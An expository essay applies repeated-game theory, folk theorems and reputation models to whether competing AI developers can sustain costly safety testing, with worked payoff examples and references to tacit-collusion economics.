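# Repeated Interaction, Reputation and the Shadow of the Future as Restraints on Corner-Cutting

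## How the prospect of meeting again can restrain a rival

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Much of it concerns rivals who deal with each other many times, because such rivals can have a selfish reason to pass up a gain today. What they do now affects how others treat them later. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Axelrod (1984) used this reasoning to explain why US senators trade favours and how the only two firms in a market can keep prices high.

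The same reasoning applies to safety. A firm cuts corners when it saves time or money by skipping safety work, putting others and sometimes itself at risk. It shows restraint when it does the work even though skipping it would be more profitable at the moment. In 2026, people inside the leading AI companies began to argue publicly about whether their employers could exercise restraint under competition. By the end of July, more than 1,200 of them had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They acknowledged that competitive pressure kept any single company from slowing alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed his company to admitting outside evaluators whatever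 its rivals did, but wrote that common limits on the rate of progress would require coordination across the industry. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask more generally when profit-maximising firms will slow to a safe pace without a government to make them.

### Two developers who meet once

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, are each about to release a new model. Each must choose whether to carry out full safety testing or skip it, without knowing the other's choice. The points below represent everything a firm cares about, and their values are the ones Axelrod used.

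| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A skips** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 5 by skipping, since skipping gets it to market first. If B skips, A gets 1 by skipping and 0 by testing, since it would pay for the tests and lose the customers. So whatever B does, A does better by skipping. B faces the same payoffs, so both skip and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both testing.

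This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Game theorists write T for the temptation payoff (5, for skipping alone), R for the reward (3, when both test), P for the punishment (1, when both skip) and S for the sucker's payoff (0, for testing alone). Any game in which T > R > P > S has the same logic. Axelrod adds the condition that R exceed the average of T and S, so that two players cannot do better than mutual restraint by taking turns exploiting each other. That condition holds here, since 3 is more than 2.5.

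Mutual skipping is also an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing strategy alone. Each firm may see that the result is bad, but a firm that tests alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0.

Axios called the position of the AI companies a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but that is a claim about payoffs and could be wrong. In the race used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a single round is not a prisoner's dilemma, because two players get 2 each if both develop unsafely and only 1 each if both are safe. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, because unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so both do better by being safe once the risk of disaster passes about 13 per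 cent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race to artificial general intelligence. It argues that racing raises the risks and makes opponents more likely to race, and so is not in a developer's interest to begin with. If that is right, some corner-cutting is a mistake that better information would correct. The 5-3-1-0 example assumes the harder case, in which each firm does gain by skipping.

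### The same game again and again

If the two firms face the same choice with every generation of models, each can react to what the other did in earlier rounds. A single round is the stage game, and the series of rounds is a repeated game.

Repetition alone is not enough to restrain a rival. Suppose both firms know that there will be exactly one hundred rounds. In round 100 there are no later rounds to consider, so both skip. In round 99 both know that the other will skip in the next round whatever they do now, so they skip again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, including the first. Real players seldom follow it that far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), people behave in long games of fixed length much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds.

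In an early trial in 1950, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. The players did not settle on constant defection. John Nash, for whom the Nash equilibrium is named, sent Flood and Dresher a short comment distinguishing games with a known last round from games without one. He noted that when there is no known last round, cooperating until the other player defects, and never again after that, is an equilibrium strategy.

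The discount factor, written δ (delta), is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to the present one's. Players prefer a point now to a point later, and there may be no next round, because a firm can go bankrupt or leave the market. δ is therefore the value a player places on a delayed point multiplied by the probability that the next round takes place. If a developer values a point in the next round at 0.9 of a point today and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a next round, δ is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A patient firm in an unstable industry can have the same discount factor as an impatient firm in a stable one.

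The round after next has weight δ², the one after that δ³, and so on. One point in every round forever is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 points when δ is 0.9 but only 2 when δ is 0.5. Writers on the subject call the influence of these later rounds on present conduct the shadow of the future, which lengthens as δ rises.

### Grim trigger and its threshold

Nash's strategy now goes by the name of grim trigger: test until the rival skips once, then skip for ever. Suppose B follows it. If A tests in every round, so does B, and A's total is

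R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If A skips now, it collects T once. From the next round on B skips, and A's best reply is to skip as well, which gives A the punishment payoff for good:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Testing is at least as good as skipping when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Collecting the terms in δ gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, and therefore

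δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the example's payoffs, the threshold for δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. A developer with a δ of 0.9 expects 30 points from lasting restraint and 14 from skipping tests now, so it tests. With a δ of 0.3, the totals are about 4.3 and 5.4, so it skips them. At 1/2, both totals are 6.

Waiting until later to skip does not change the comparison, because the firms face the same choice in every round as long as both have tested so far. The threat is also credible, because the punisher would still want to carry it out when the time came. Against a rival who will skip for ever, skipping yields 1 and testing yields 0.

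A threshold of one half is fairly easy to meet. If the firms were perfectly patient, a coin toss after each round to decide whether there would be another would be just enough to sustain restraint. But the threshold depends on the payoffs. If the prize for skipping alone rises from 5 to 21, the threshold rises to 18/20, or 0.9, and if the prize rises to 201, the threshold is 0.99. Restraint becomes easier when mutual corner-cutting is worse for the firms themselves, because a lower P makes the punishment harsher.

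The formula gives a condition under which restraint can last, but meeting it does not guarantee restraint. If two firms expect each other to skip in every round, skipping is also an equilibrium, however patient they are, so expectations matter as well as δ. The folk theorems, a family of results about repeated games, show that patient players can sustain many other outcomes too.

### Retaliation, reputation and a future worth keeping

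Under grim trigger, A tests only because B would otherwise stop testing, so B must be able to see what A does. In the derivation, B finds out after one round. If B needs two, A collects the temptation payoff twice before the punishment begins, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Fudenberg and Koh find the same weakness in their model of AI development, where a firm can build up capability in private before it deploys. The longer it takes the rival to observe that capability, the more the firm gains from a secret sprint.

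A developer may also hold back because of people outside the contest. Customers can leave, and regulators can impose heavier rules. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that a company which expects to deal with such people for a long time should count the cost of unsafe products as its own. This kind of reputation, held with third parties, also depends on δ, since the lost sales lie in the future. But it doesn't require retaliation from a rival, so even a monopolist can have a reputation to protect. It does require an audience that can tell careful work from careless work, and Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers of advanced AI can do so, any more than air travellers can judge aviation software. A firm also may not lose customers when the people it harms are bystanders. Axelrod's basic model deliberately excludes reputation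 with third parties, since his players know nothing about each other beyond their own past interactions.

A firm with a valuable future may also test simply because an accident would destroy that future, even if no one had made a threat and no rival or customer ever learned that it had skipped. In the example, with δ at 0.9 and a rival that always tests, skipping gains the firm 2 points now, while mutual testing from the next round on is worth 27 points today. If skipping risks an accident that would close the firm for good, the expected loss outweighs the gain once the chance of that accident passes 2 in 27, or about 7 per cent a round.

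Shared danger can leave both caution and recklessness stable, because a firm's best choice still depends on what its rival does. Suppose an accident at either firm ends the business of both, and each firm that skips testing adds a one-in-ten chance of an accident in every round. Against a rival that always tests, the future is worth 27 points, so a one-in-ten risk of losing it outweighs the 2 points gained by skipping. If the rival always skips, the future is worth only about 3 points, and the added risk means an expected loss of about 0.3 points, which is less than the 1 point that skipping gains.

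Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result in a much richer setting. Their two firms choose how fast to develop, and the danger of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as capability runs ahead of safety. Racing means developing at full speed; pacing means slowing so that capability does not outrun safety. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. In a middle range, both are. When the risk is high, racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Fear of the disaster then restrains the leader without any threat from its rival. Where the risk stays below that upper level, the threat of grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing, provided that each firm would always earn at least as much from pacing together as from racing together.

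People often group these restraints together as long-term self-interest, which does no harm for many purposes, but the restraints respond differently when circumstances change. If B is caught skipping tests, a firm that tested only under grim trigger will stop testing, while a firm that tested for its customers' sake has as much reason to test as before. Secrecy weakens retaliation and reputation but does not reduce the fear of an accident. An observer cannot tell from two firms' clean records whether they test for the same reason.

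### When the next round may not come

All of this depends on there being a next round. A steady risk that the contest will end does little to weaken restraint, since a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round caps δ at 0.9, well above one half. The danger is greater if the firms can see the end coming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Becker and Cudd that restraint can unravel even without a fixed last date. If both players know that the chance of another round will at some stage fall too low to sustain restraint and stay there, they will skip from that stage on and so, by the reasoning about round 100, from the beginning. Each player must work out when that stage comes and be sure that the other has done so too, which is a lot to assume.

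Why the contest might end matters as much as how likely it is to end. A chance that it ends for reasons unconnected with testing lowers δ and weakens restraint, while a chance that corner-cutting itself would end it gives rivals a reason to be careful. Axelrod left endings that depend on the players' behavior for later work, remarking that even a player who cannot retaliate may be worth sparing, like the goose that lays golden eggs.

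He also assumed that neither player could eliminate the other. That may not hold for AI developers if one of them could gain a decisive lead, one so large that rivals could no longer catch up or retaliate. In 2019 Askell and colleagues thought that the case for a definite finishing line was speculative and that AI might instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, but they allowed that very rapid progress would probably widen the gaps between companies. By September 2026 Amodei was writing that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors across the industry. Whether restraint survives when one round may be the last, or may decide everything that follows, is therefore a practical question.

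No one has watched an AI race run to its end, so most of the evidence is indirect. Mathematical models show what follows from assumed payoffs but can't establish what the payoffs are. Computer tournaments test strategies against one another under rules the organiser chooses, and laboratory experiments show how people, and lately language models, behave when the stakes are small. In cartels, real rivals keep agreements that no court will enforce, though these agreements cover prices and output, not safety. The chemical and nuclear industries' attempts to police their own safety are closer to the subject, as are the losses of sales, staff and share value that firms suffer after unsafe conduct. The most direct evidence is the short record of what AI developers have promised one another and then done.

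## Folk theorems: the conditions under which rival firms can sustain safety restraint

Grim trigger shows that two patient firms can go on testing for as long as they expect to keep meeting. The folk theorems are much more general results of the same kind. They are called folk theorems because game theorists widely knew the first of them in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Economists use them mainly to study tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. A developer that forgoes the profit from skipping its tests is in much the same position as a shop that forgoes the profit from undercutting its rival. The conditions for tacit collusion are therefore a fair guide to those for safety restraint, although the analogy fails in places and the public wants safety restraint but not collusion.

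### What Friedman and Fudenberg and Maskin proved

A combination of average payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by some pattern of play. In the example with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two firms can average 3 each by always testing, or 2.5 each by taking turns to skip. They can't average 4 each, because they can earn at most 6 points between them in any round.

A payoff is individually rational if it is higher than the player's minimax payoff, which is the most the player can secure when its rivals do their worst. The worst B can do to A is to skip, and A can then still get 1 by skipping too, so the minimax payoff is 1 for each firm.

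According to the original folk theorem, any feasible and individually rational payoffs can arise in an equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game if the players are patient enough. In the proof, everyone follows the pattern that produces those payoffs, and if one player departs from it, the others permanently hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force on it. A single gain, however large, can't outweigh a permanent loss for a player who cares enough about the future. The weakness of this argument is that the punishment may hurt the punishers so much that they would not go through with it.

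Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a milder punishment. After any deviation, the players return permanently to an equilibrium of the stage game, as in the grim trigger strategy from the testing example. The threat is credible because no player gains by deviating alone from such an equilibrium. But the result covers only outcomes that give every player more than the stage-game equilibrium does.

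Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that with two players, any feasible and individually rational payoffs can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ is close enough to 1. Subgame perfection rules out empty threats by requiring the strategies to remain an equilibrium after any history, including one in which somebody has cheated. After a departure, both players keep each other's payoffs low for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original pattern. If either eases off early, the count starts again. The punishment must be long enough to wipe out the gain from cheating, yet mild enough overall that a player prefers completing it to restarting it.

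With three or more players, there may be no way to impose the harshest punishment on everyone at once. In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution, the other players punish the cheat and then receive a small bonus for doing so. This works only if the players' payoffs can vary independently, a requirement Fudenberg and Maskin call the full-dimensionality condition. In their example of three players who always receive identical payoffs, nobody can reward or punish one player without doing the same to the others, so the theorem fails.

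In the testing example, when both firms skip testing, each gets 1, the lowest payoff its rival can hold it to, so Friedman's theorem covers every outcome of interest. Fudenberg and Maskin's result matters when rivals can punish each other more severely than by abandoning their own safety precautions.

Both theorems also apply to many outcomes other than full restraint. Suppose A tests in every round and B skips one round in four. A averages 2.25 points and B 3.5, so sufficiently patient firms can sustain that too. B could skip almost two rounds in three before A did as badly as it would if both firms always skipped. Firms can be stuck in an arrangement where one does most of the safety work and neither gains by leaving.

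### Patience and the length of a round

In the prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an illustration, the threshold for δ is one half, as in the testing example. Defection in every round is the only equilibrium until δ reaches one half, when many others appear at once. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, warn that only very simple models have such a sharp threshold. More often, firms can sustain no restraint below one level of δ, full restraint above a higher level, and partial restraint in between. Developers choose how much to test as well as whether to test, so partial restraint is a real possibility for them.

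δ is the weight a firm puts on the next round, so it depends on how long a round lasts. Suppose a developer values a point next year at 0.8 of a point now. If new models come out every three months, its δ is about 0.95. If they come out every four years, its δ is 0.41, and restraint fails in the testing example although the firm is no less patient. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government bought vaccines in bulk for this reason. Large, infrequent orders gave each supplier more to win by undercutting the others and delayed retaliation. A rare, very expensive new generation of models resembles a bulk order, so frequent small releases are better for restraint.

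Growth makes later rounds worth more. In Ivaldi and colleagues' basic model of two firms setting prices, growth of 50 per cent a round lowers the patience threshold from 0.5 to 0.33. The prospect of being overtaken makes later rounds worth less. A 20 per cent chance each round that an outsider's invention will wipe out both firms raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.625, and at a 50 per cent chance no degree of patience is enough. AI development combines rapid growth with rapid innovation, so the net effect could go either way. Ivaldi and colleagues think innovation undermines collusion enough that competition authorities can worry less about it in innovation-driven industries.

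### More firms, and firms that differ

Suppose n identical firms sell the same product and share a total profit of 1. Each earns 1/n by keeping its price up. A firm that undercuts the rest by a penny takes the whole market for one round, and the price war that follows leaves everyone with nothing. In the notation of the prisoner's dilemma, R is 1/n, T is 1 and P is 0, so the threshold (T − R)/(T − P) becomes

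δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Each extra firm gives a cheat more customers to take and gives every firm a smaller share to protect.

The formula probably overstates how hard it is to sustain safety restraint. A firm that skips tests may release its model some weeks sooner, but it would seldom win every customer. If it takes only half of its rivals' sales, the threshold is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which starts lower but still rises with the number of firms.

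| Number of firms | Threshold if a cheat takes the whole market | Threshold if a cheat takes half of its rivals' sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

These figures are for identical firms. When firms differ, the condition has to hold for each of them separately, so restraint depends on the firm with the most to gain from cutting corners or the least to lose from a breakdown. In the testing example, if A is a strong developer that would get 2 points instead of 1 when both firms skip, its threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67, because a breakdown hurts it less. A weak developer may also have a higher threshold. If B gets only 2 points when both firms test, because most customers prefer A, then B's threshold is 0.75.

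Firms can sometimes fix this by giving the reluctant one a better deal. Ivaldi and colleagues give an example with two patient firms and a "maverick" that cares mostly about the present. If the patient firms have a δ of 0.9, they can keep the maverick in line even when its δ is as low as 0.2, but they must leave it 80 per cent of the market. It's hard to see an equivalent for safety, because letting the least patient developer do less testing would weaken the restraint that the concession was meant to secure.

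Meeting in several markets can also help firms sustain restraint, because a firm that cheats in one risks retaliation in all of them. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms that have one market to themselves and share a second with a third firm. Cooperation in the second market alone would require a δ of 0.67, but linking the two markets lowers the requirement for the pair to 0.6.

Competition authorities seem to regard a large number of firms, or large differences in their size, as serious obstacles to tacit collusion. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, examined the European Commission's merger decisions to infer when it expected tacit collusion. The Commission thought it rare and largely confined to markets with two firms of roughly equal size. This is evidence of what a regulator believes, and some of those beliefs presumably came from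 models like these.

### When the temptation changes from round to round

The gain from skipping tests probably varies from round to round. It may be much larger when a technical advance has just opened a new market, or when a rival is about to launch.

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, analysed the equivalent problem for prices. In their model, demand fluctuates unpredictably, and all firms see its current level before they set their prices. The gain from undercutting depends on current demand, whereas the punishment depends on average future demand. A boom therefore raises the gain without raising the punishment, so firms are most tempted to cheat when demand is high.

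In the testing example, a firm with a δ of 0.6 loses future payoffs worth 3 points if its rival stops testing for good. Skipping tests in an ordinary round would gain it only 2 points, so it tests. If the payoff for skipping alone occasionally jumps from 5 to 10, the gain in that round is 7 points, and the threat of losing 3 is far too small to deter the firm from skipping.

In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms keep their arrangement from collapsing in a boom by lowering their price just far enough that undercutting no longer pays, and they raise it again afterwards. Developers in the same position would relax their common standard for the most valuable releases, so that each had less to gain by skipping what remained. That would preserve the arrangement, but the models people most want to use, which may well be the most capable ones, would get the least testing.

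The effect depends on whether a firm that cheats can serve the customers it wins. Rotemberg and Saloner noted in the 1984 version of their paper that a firm whose costs rise steeply will not want to supply every customer who comes to it. A developer already short of computing power has less reason to rush out a model to attract extra users. But the same shortage would limit its ability to punish a rival by taking that rival's customers.

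### Delay in finding out

If B takes two rounds to respond instead of one, the threshold in the testing example rises from 0.50 to 0.71, as already noted. More generally, suppose that A's skipping goes unanswered for L rounds. A collects T in each of those rounds and P in every round after them, which is worth

T(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + δ^L P/(1 − δ).

Testing throughout is worth R/(1 − δ). It is at least as good as skipping when R ≥ T(1 − δ^L) + δ^L P, which rearranges to

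δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the example's payoffs, the right-hand side is one half, so a delay of four rounds raises the threshold to 0.84. The effect is the same whether B is slow to notice or slow to react. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same condition for firms that see each other's prices immediately but can change their own only every few periods.

The formula also gives the longest delay at which firms can still sustain restraint. For a firm with a δ of 0.9, the limit is six rounds when the prize for skipping is 5 points and one round when it is 21. Firms therefore need faster information when the stakes are higher, which is also when the private build-up of capability in Fudenberg and Koh's model is most harmful.

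### Signals that can mislead

Often a firm never learns for certain what its rival did and sees only a result that the rival's conduct made more likely. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled colluding firms in this position. Each firm knows its own output but can't see the others'. All of them see the market price, which falls if a firm produces too much or if demand is weak.

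The firms settle on a trigger price and hold back production as long as the market price stays above it. When the price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed number of periods, then go back to holding back. A firm that produced a little extra would earn more immediately but would make a costly spell of competition more likely. In equilibrium the two effects balance, so no firm overproduces.

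Since no firm ever cheats, weak demand causes every one of these price wars, and the firms know it. They fight anyway because if they started to excuse low prices on the assumption that no one had cheated, a firm could overproduce and blame weak demand. Green and Porter describe an industry with a 2.5 per cent chance each week that the price will fall below the trigger. It would have about one price war a year, each lasting ten weeks.

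The same logic applies when firms observe accidents instead of prices. Suppose two developers with a δ of 0.9 can't observe each other's tests and can see only whether a serious accident has happened somewhere in the industry. The chance of an accident is 5 per cent a round if both test and 50 per cent if one of them skips testing, and the points already include the damage. They adopt the rule that after any accident both stop testing for a while and then resume. The punishment must last at least four rounds to make cheating unprofitable. With a four-round punishment, the two firms would spend about one round in six without testing, even though neither ever broke the rule.

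If accidents happen in 10 per cent of rounds despite full testing, the punishment must last five rounds. If they happen in 20 per cent, no punishment is long enough, because an accident is weak evidence of cheating and the firms punish each other so often that they have little to lose by cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues find a similar limit in a simplified version of Green and Porter's model, where a firm that sells nothing can't tell whether a rival undercut it or demand vanished. If the chance that demand vanishes is above one half, even perfectly patient firms can't collude.

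Green and Porter acknowledge that their model assumes a special kind of industry, one that is stable and whose firms compete only on quantity. A young industry with fast-changing products doesn't fit that description. More generally, a visible breakdown in restraint is weak evidence that somebody cheated or that restraint has failed for good. This idea is hard to test even on prices. Green and Porter cite the American railways of the 1880s as a likely example of their theory, and Rotemberg and Saloner cite the same railways in support of theirs.

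### Knowing whom to blame

Green and Porter's firms have to punish everybody because a low price can't be traced to any one firm. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, considered games in which players see only a public outcome that imperfectly reflects everyone's conduct. They showed that the folk theorem still holds for sufficiently patient players if, roughly, cheating by one player changes the odds of the outcomes differently from cheating by another.

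When the evidence implicates one player, the others can punish that player in a way that benefits themselves, so the group as a whole loses little even if the suspect was innocent. If the evidence doesn't show who is responsible, the only deterrent is a punishment that everyone suffers, and each false alarm wastes some of the value of cooperating.

Tracing accidents is therefore important for AI developers. If investigators can establish whose model was involved and which tests its developer ran, customers and contracts can move from that developer to its rivals. If the public hears only that "an AI system" failed, the whole industry suffers, including the firms that tested. Ivaldi and colleagues make a similar point about trade associations that publish sales figures. Figures for individual firms help expose a firm that is cheating, but industry totals help much less, and even detailed figures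 may be of little use if they come out late.

Noisy signals are a bigger problem when there are many players. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) deals with games in which one player's conduct hardly changes the signals that others receive, as often happens when there are many players. For a fixed δ, every equilibrium is then close to a series of stage-game equilibria, which in a prisoner's dilemma means that nearly everyone defects nearly all the time. Hundreds of companies adapting the same freely available model might be a large game in this sense, but a handful of leading developers who watch each other closely are not.

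### Safety work is harder to see than a price

Firms can also cut prices secretly, and the economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that this was the greatest obstacle to collusion among firms protected from new entrants. But a price cut has to be offered to a customer, who may mention it to a rival, and the rival loses sales. A skipped safety test can leave no trace outside the company, because most of the time nothing goes wrong and the model sells just as well.

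A rival can see when a developer releases a model and what it publishes about the tests, but can't easily see how hard the testers looked for problems or whether managers acted on what they found. Safety work resembles research more than it resembles pricing, and Ivaldi and colleagues consider collusion on research and development "very unlikely" because firms can't monitor one another's projects and the results are slow and uncertain.

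Cheating is also hard to define. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether a Christmas promotion breaks an unspoken understanding to keep prices up, and developers would face harder versions of this question. A firm that halves its testing time may have cut corners or found a better method, and its rivals could disagree in good faith about which.

Firms can reduce some of these obstacles. They can't make a competitor's demand less random, but they can let outsiders inspect their own tests, as Amodei has offered to do. Inspection shortens the delay, reduces the noise and shows which firm the evidence concerns. How much it helps depends on whether rivals believe the inspectors and what the inspectors are free to tell them.

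### Possible is not the same as likely

Even when every condition holds, the theorems show only that rational firms might choose restraint. All firms skipping safety work is also an equilibrium, however patient the firms are and however good the monitoring is. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), in setting up an experiment on the subject, makes the same point about mutual defection in any repeated prisoner's dilemma.

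Economists often choose among the many possible equilibria by assuming that firms will reach the most profitable one. Rotemberg and Saloner do this and describe it as one standard technique. The assumption is convenient for working out how much collusion an industry could support, but it is a poor basis for predicting that developers will be careful. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that theory alone can't establish whether firms in a given market are colluding, and the same must be true of safety restraint.

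Some equilibria are nonetheless easier to reach than others. Suppose A thinks that B will either play grim trigger or skip in every round, and must choose between the same two strategies. With δ at 0.9, A gains 16 points from playing grim trigger if B does the same, and loses 1 point if B always skips. A should therefore play grim trigger even if it sees only a 6 per cent chance that B will. With δ at 0.6, restraint is still an equilibrium, but A can gain only 1 point, so it needs to see at least a 50 per cent chance. Restraint can therefore withstand more mistrust when patience is well above the threshold than when it is just above it.

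Communication might give firms the missing confidence. Green and Porter allow that their firms could settle on a trigger price and a punishment length without discussion, but think it more natural to assume an explicit agreement because the firms have so much to coordinate. Davies and Olczak (2008) contrast the Commission's picture of tacit collusion between two equal firms with a sample of prosecuted cartels, which averaged six members, often of very different sizes. This suggests that talking allows larger and more varied groups to cooperate, though Davies and Olczak caution that the evidence is indirect, and undetected cartels may look different.

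A promise of restraint carries little information in a single round, because a developer that means to skip its tests will make the same promise. That developer gets 5 points if its rival tests and 1 if the rival skips, so it too will urge the rival to test. In a repeated game with δ above the threshold, each firm can at least use these promises to learn which of several stable outcomes the other has in mind.

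A common standard can partly replace negotiation. Economists use the term focal point for a solution that stands out enough for each party to expect the others to choose it. Round numbers and equal shares are typical examples. Ivaldi and colleagues observe that focal points become less obvious as firms grow in number and differ more from one another. A published testing standard could provide a focal point, and a crude standard may work better than a subtle one. Ivaldi and colleagues report that record companies have been accused of pricing all their discs in a few simple categories to make departures easy to spot. Requiring a fixed number of weeks of outside testing before each release would suit some models badly, but everyone could see whether a developer had complied.

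Whether rival firms sustain restraint probably depends heavily on their history. Firms that have watched each other test through several releases have some reason to expect more testing, and that expectation encourages them to keep testing too. A history of rushing encourages more rushing in the same way. A newcomer has no record for the others to go by, and Ivaldi and colleagues note that an entrant can unsettle colluding firms for a time, until the industry finds a new pattern that includes it.

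## How reputation with customers, staff and regulators works in theory

Customers, employees and regulators can punish a developer for skipping tests without cutting corners themselves, unlike a rival that retaliates under grim trigger. Economists first worked out this restraint for ordinary goods whose quality buyers can't judge in advance. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) assumed that no court enforces promises, that managers care only about wealth, and that buyers know which firm made each product and tell one another at once about a bad purchase. Even so, firms cheat if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because they earn nothing extra on future sales and so lose nothing when customers leave.

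Buyers who want quality must therefore pay more than it costs to produce. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money". Buyers also have reason to distrust a very low price, because a firm that earns little or no premium has little future profit to lose if it cuts quality and customers leave.

### How large a temptation a good name can resist

Let m be the premium that a firm earns in each round while customers trust it. Skipping the tests in one round saves the firm c, and customers find out with probability d. If they do, they leave from the next round on, and the firm loses

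δm + δ²m + … = δm/(1 − δ).

The expected loss is d times this amount, so the firm does the tests as long as

c ≤ dδm/(1 − δ).

With a δ of 0.9 and a premium of 10, the firm resists any saving up to 90 if customers always find out. If they find out only one time in five, the limit falls to 18. That limit also holds for a firm that plans to skip in every round until someone notices, because it faces the same gamble each time.

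Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived an equivalent condition and mentioned that buyers may find safety features hard to judge even after purchase. To deter a saving of 90 when d is 0.2, customers would have to pay a premium of 50 a round instead of 10. Late discovery also weakens this restraint, as it does retaliation. If customers always find out, but only after four rounds, the largest saving per round that the firm resists falls from 90 to about 19.

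A firm's incentive to stay honest depends on the premium it expects to earn later. A developer that loses money today may still have a valuable reputation to protect, and Klein and Leffler note that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium to stay honest. But under this model, a developer that expects a price war to keep profits at zero indefinitely has no reason to test.

High premiums also attract new firms. In Klein and Leffler's account, firms then compete by spending on things that would be worthless if customers left, such as advertising or an expensive sign. This spending works like collateral. Assets that a firm could resell at full price don't count, so an AI developer's chips would be poor collateral if other companies were eager to buy them.

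In Shapiro's model, new firms have to sell good products at the price of poor ones until they have proved themselves, and the premium they charge later makes up for their early losses. If customers trusted new firms immediately, a fly-by-night firm could sell poor products at the premium price for one round and disappear.

A legal minimum standard makes reputation more effective, because it reduces what a firm can save by cheating. Suppose full testing costs 90 more than no testing, and an enforced law requires tests that account for 60 of that. The firm can then save only 30 by cheating, so the premium needed to deter it falls from 10 a round to about 3.3. Shapiro weighs this benefit against the loss to buyers who would have preferred the cheaper products that the standard bans.

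### Adding staff and regulators

Klein and Leffler wrote about customers, but noted that the value of future dealings can lead people to keep promises of any kind. A developer with a reputation for care may keep engineers who would otherwise leave, or face fewer inspections. Its expected loss from cutting corners therefore includes the value of each group's trust, weighted by the chance that the group finds out.

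Employees may matter more than their share of the premium suggests, because they can see inside the firm. Suppose customers' trust is worth 8 a round and they would notice skipped tests 10 per cent of the time, while staff goodwill is worth only 2 but staff would notice 90 per cent of the time. With δ at 0.9, the firm keeps testing as long as skipping the tests would save no more than 9 × (0.8 + 1.8), or 23.4, and staff account for more than two-thirds of that limit. If employees told customers whatever they saw, the limit would rise to 81. A confidentiality agreement that stopped them from doing so would bring it back down to 23.4.

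### Passing for a careful firm

The premium model has the same weakness as the folk theorems. If customers expect poor quality whatever the firm does, they won't pay the premium, and the firm has no reason to provide anything better. In their survey *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) point out that calling an equilibrium in these models a reputation adds nothing to the formal analysis. A second family of models assumes instead that customers are unsure what type of firm they face.

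In the survey's main example, a firm chooses high or low effort in each round, and a new customer decides whether to rely on it or play safe. If the customer relies on the firm, the firm gets 2 from high effort and 3 from low. If the customer plays safe, the firm gets 0 from high effort and 1 from low. Customers rely on the firm only if they think high effort is at least as likely as low. In a single round, the firm chooses low effort because it gets 1 more that way whatever the customer does. The customer expects this and plays safe, so the firm gets 1.

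Suppose customers see a 1 per cent chance that the firm is a committed type, which always makes a high effort. An ordinary firm can imitate that type. Any customer who plays safe must think the chance of high effort is one half or less, so if the firm makes a high effort anyway, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that later customers assign to the committed type. Six doublings raise it from 1 per cent to 64 per cent, and by then customers rely on the firm.

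The imitator therefore gets 0 in at most six rounds and 2 in all the others. Even if the six bad rounds come first, its discounted average is 2δ⁶, which is about 1.06 when δ is 0.9 and 1.88 when δ is 0.99. Fudenberg and Levine (1989) proved the general result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. If customers give any positive probability to the committed type, a sufficiently patient firm earns, in every equilibrium, nearly as much as if it could publicly bind itself to its best course of action.

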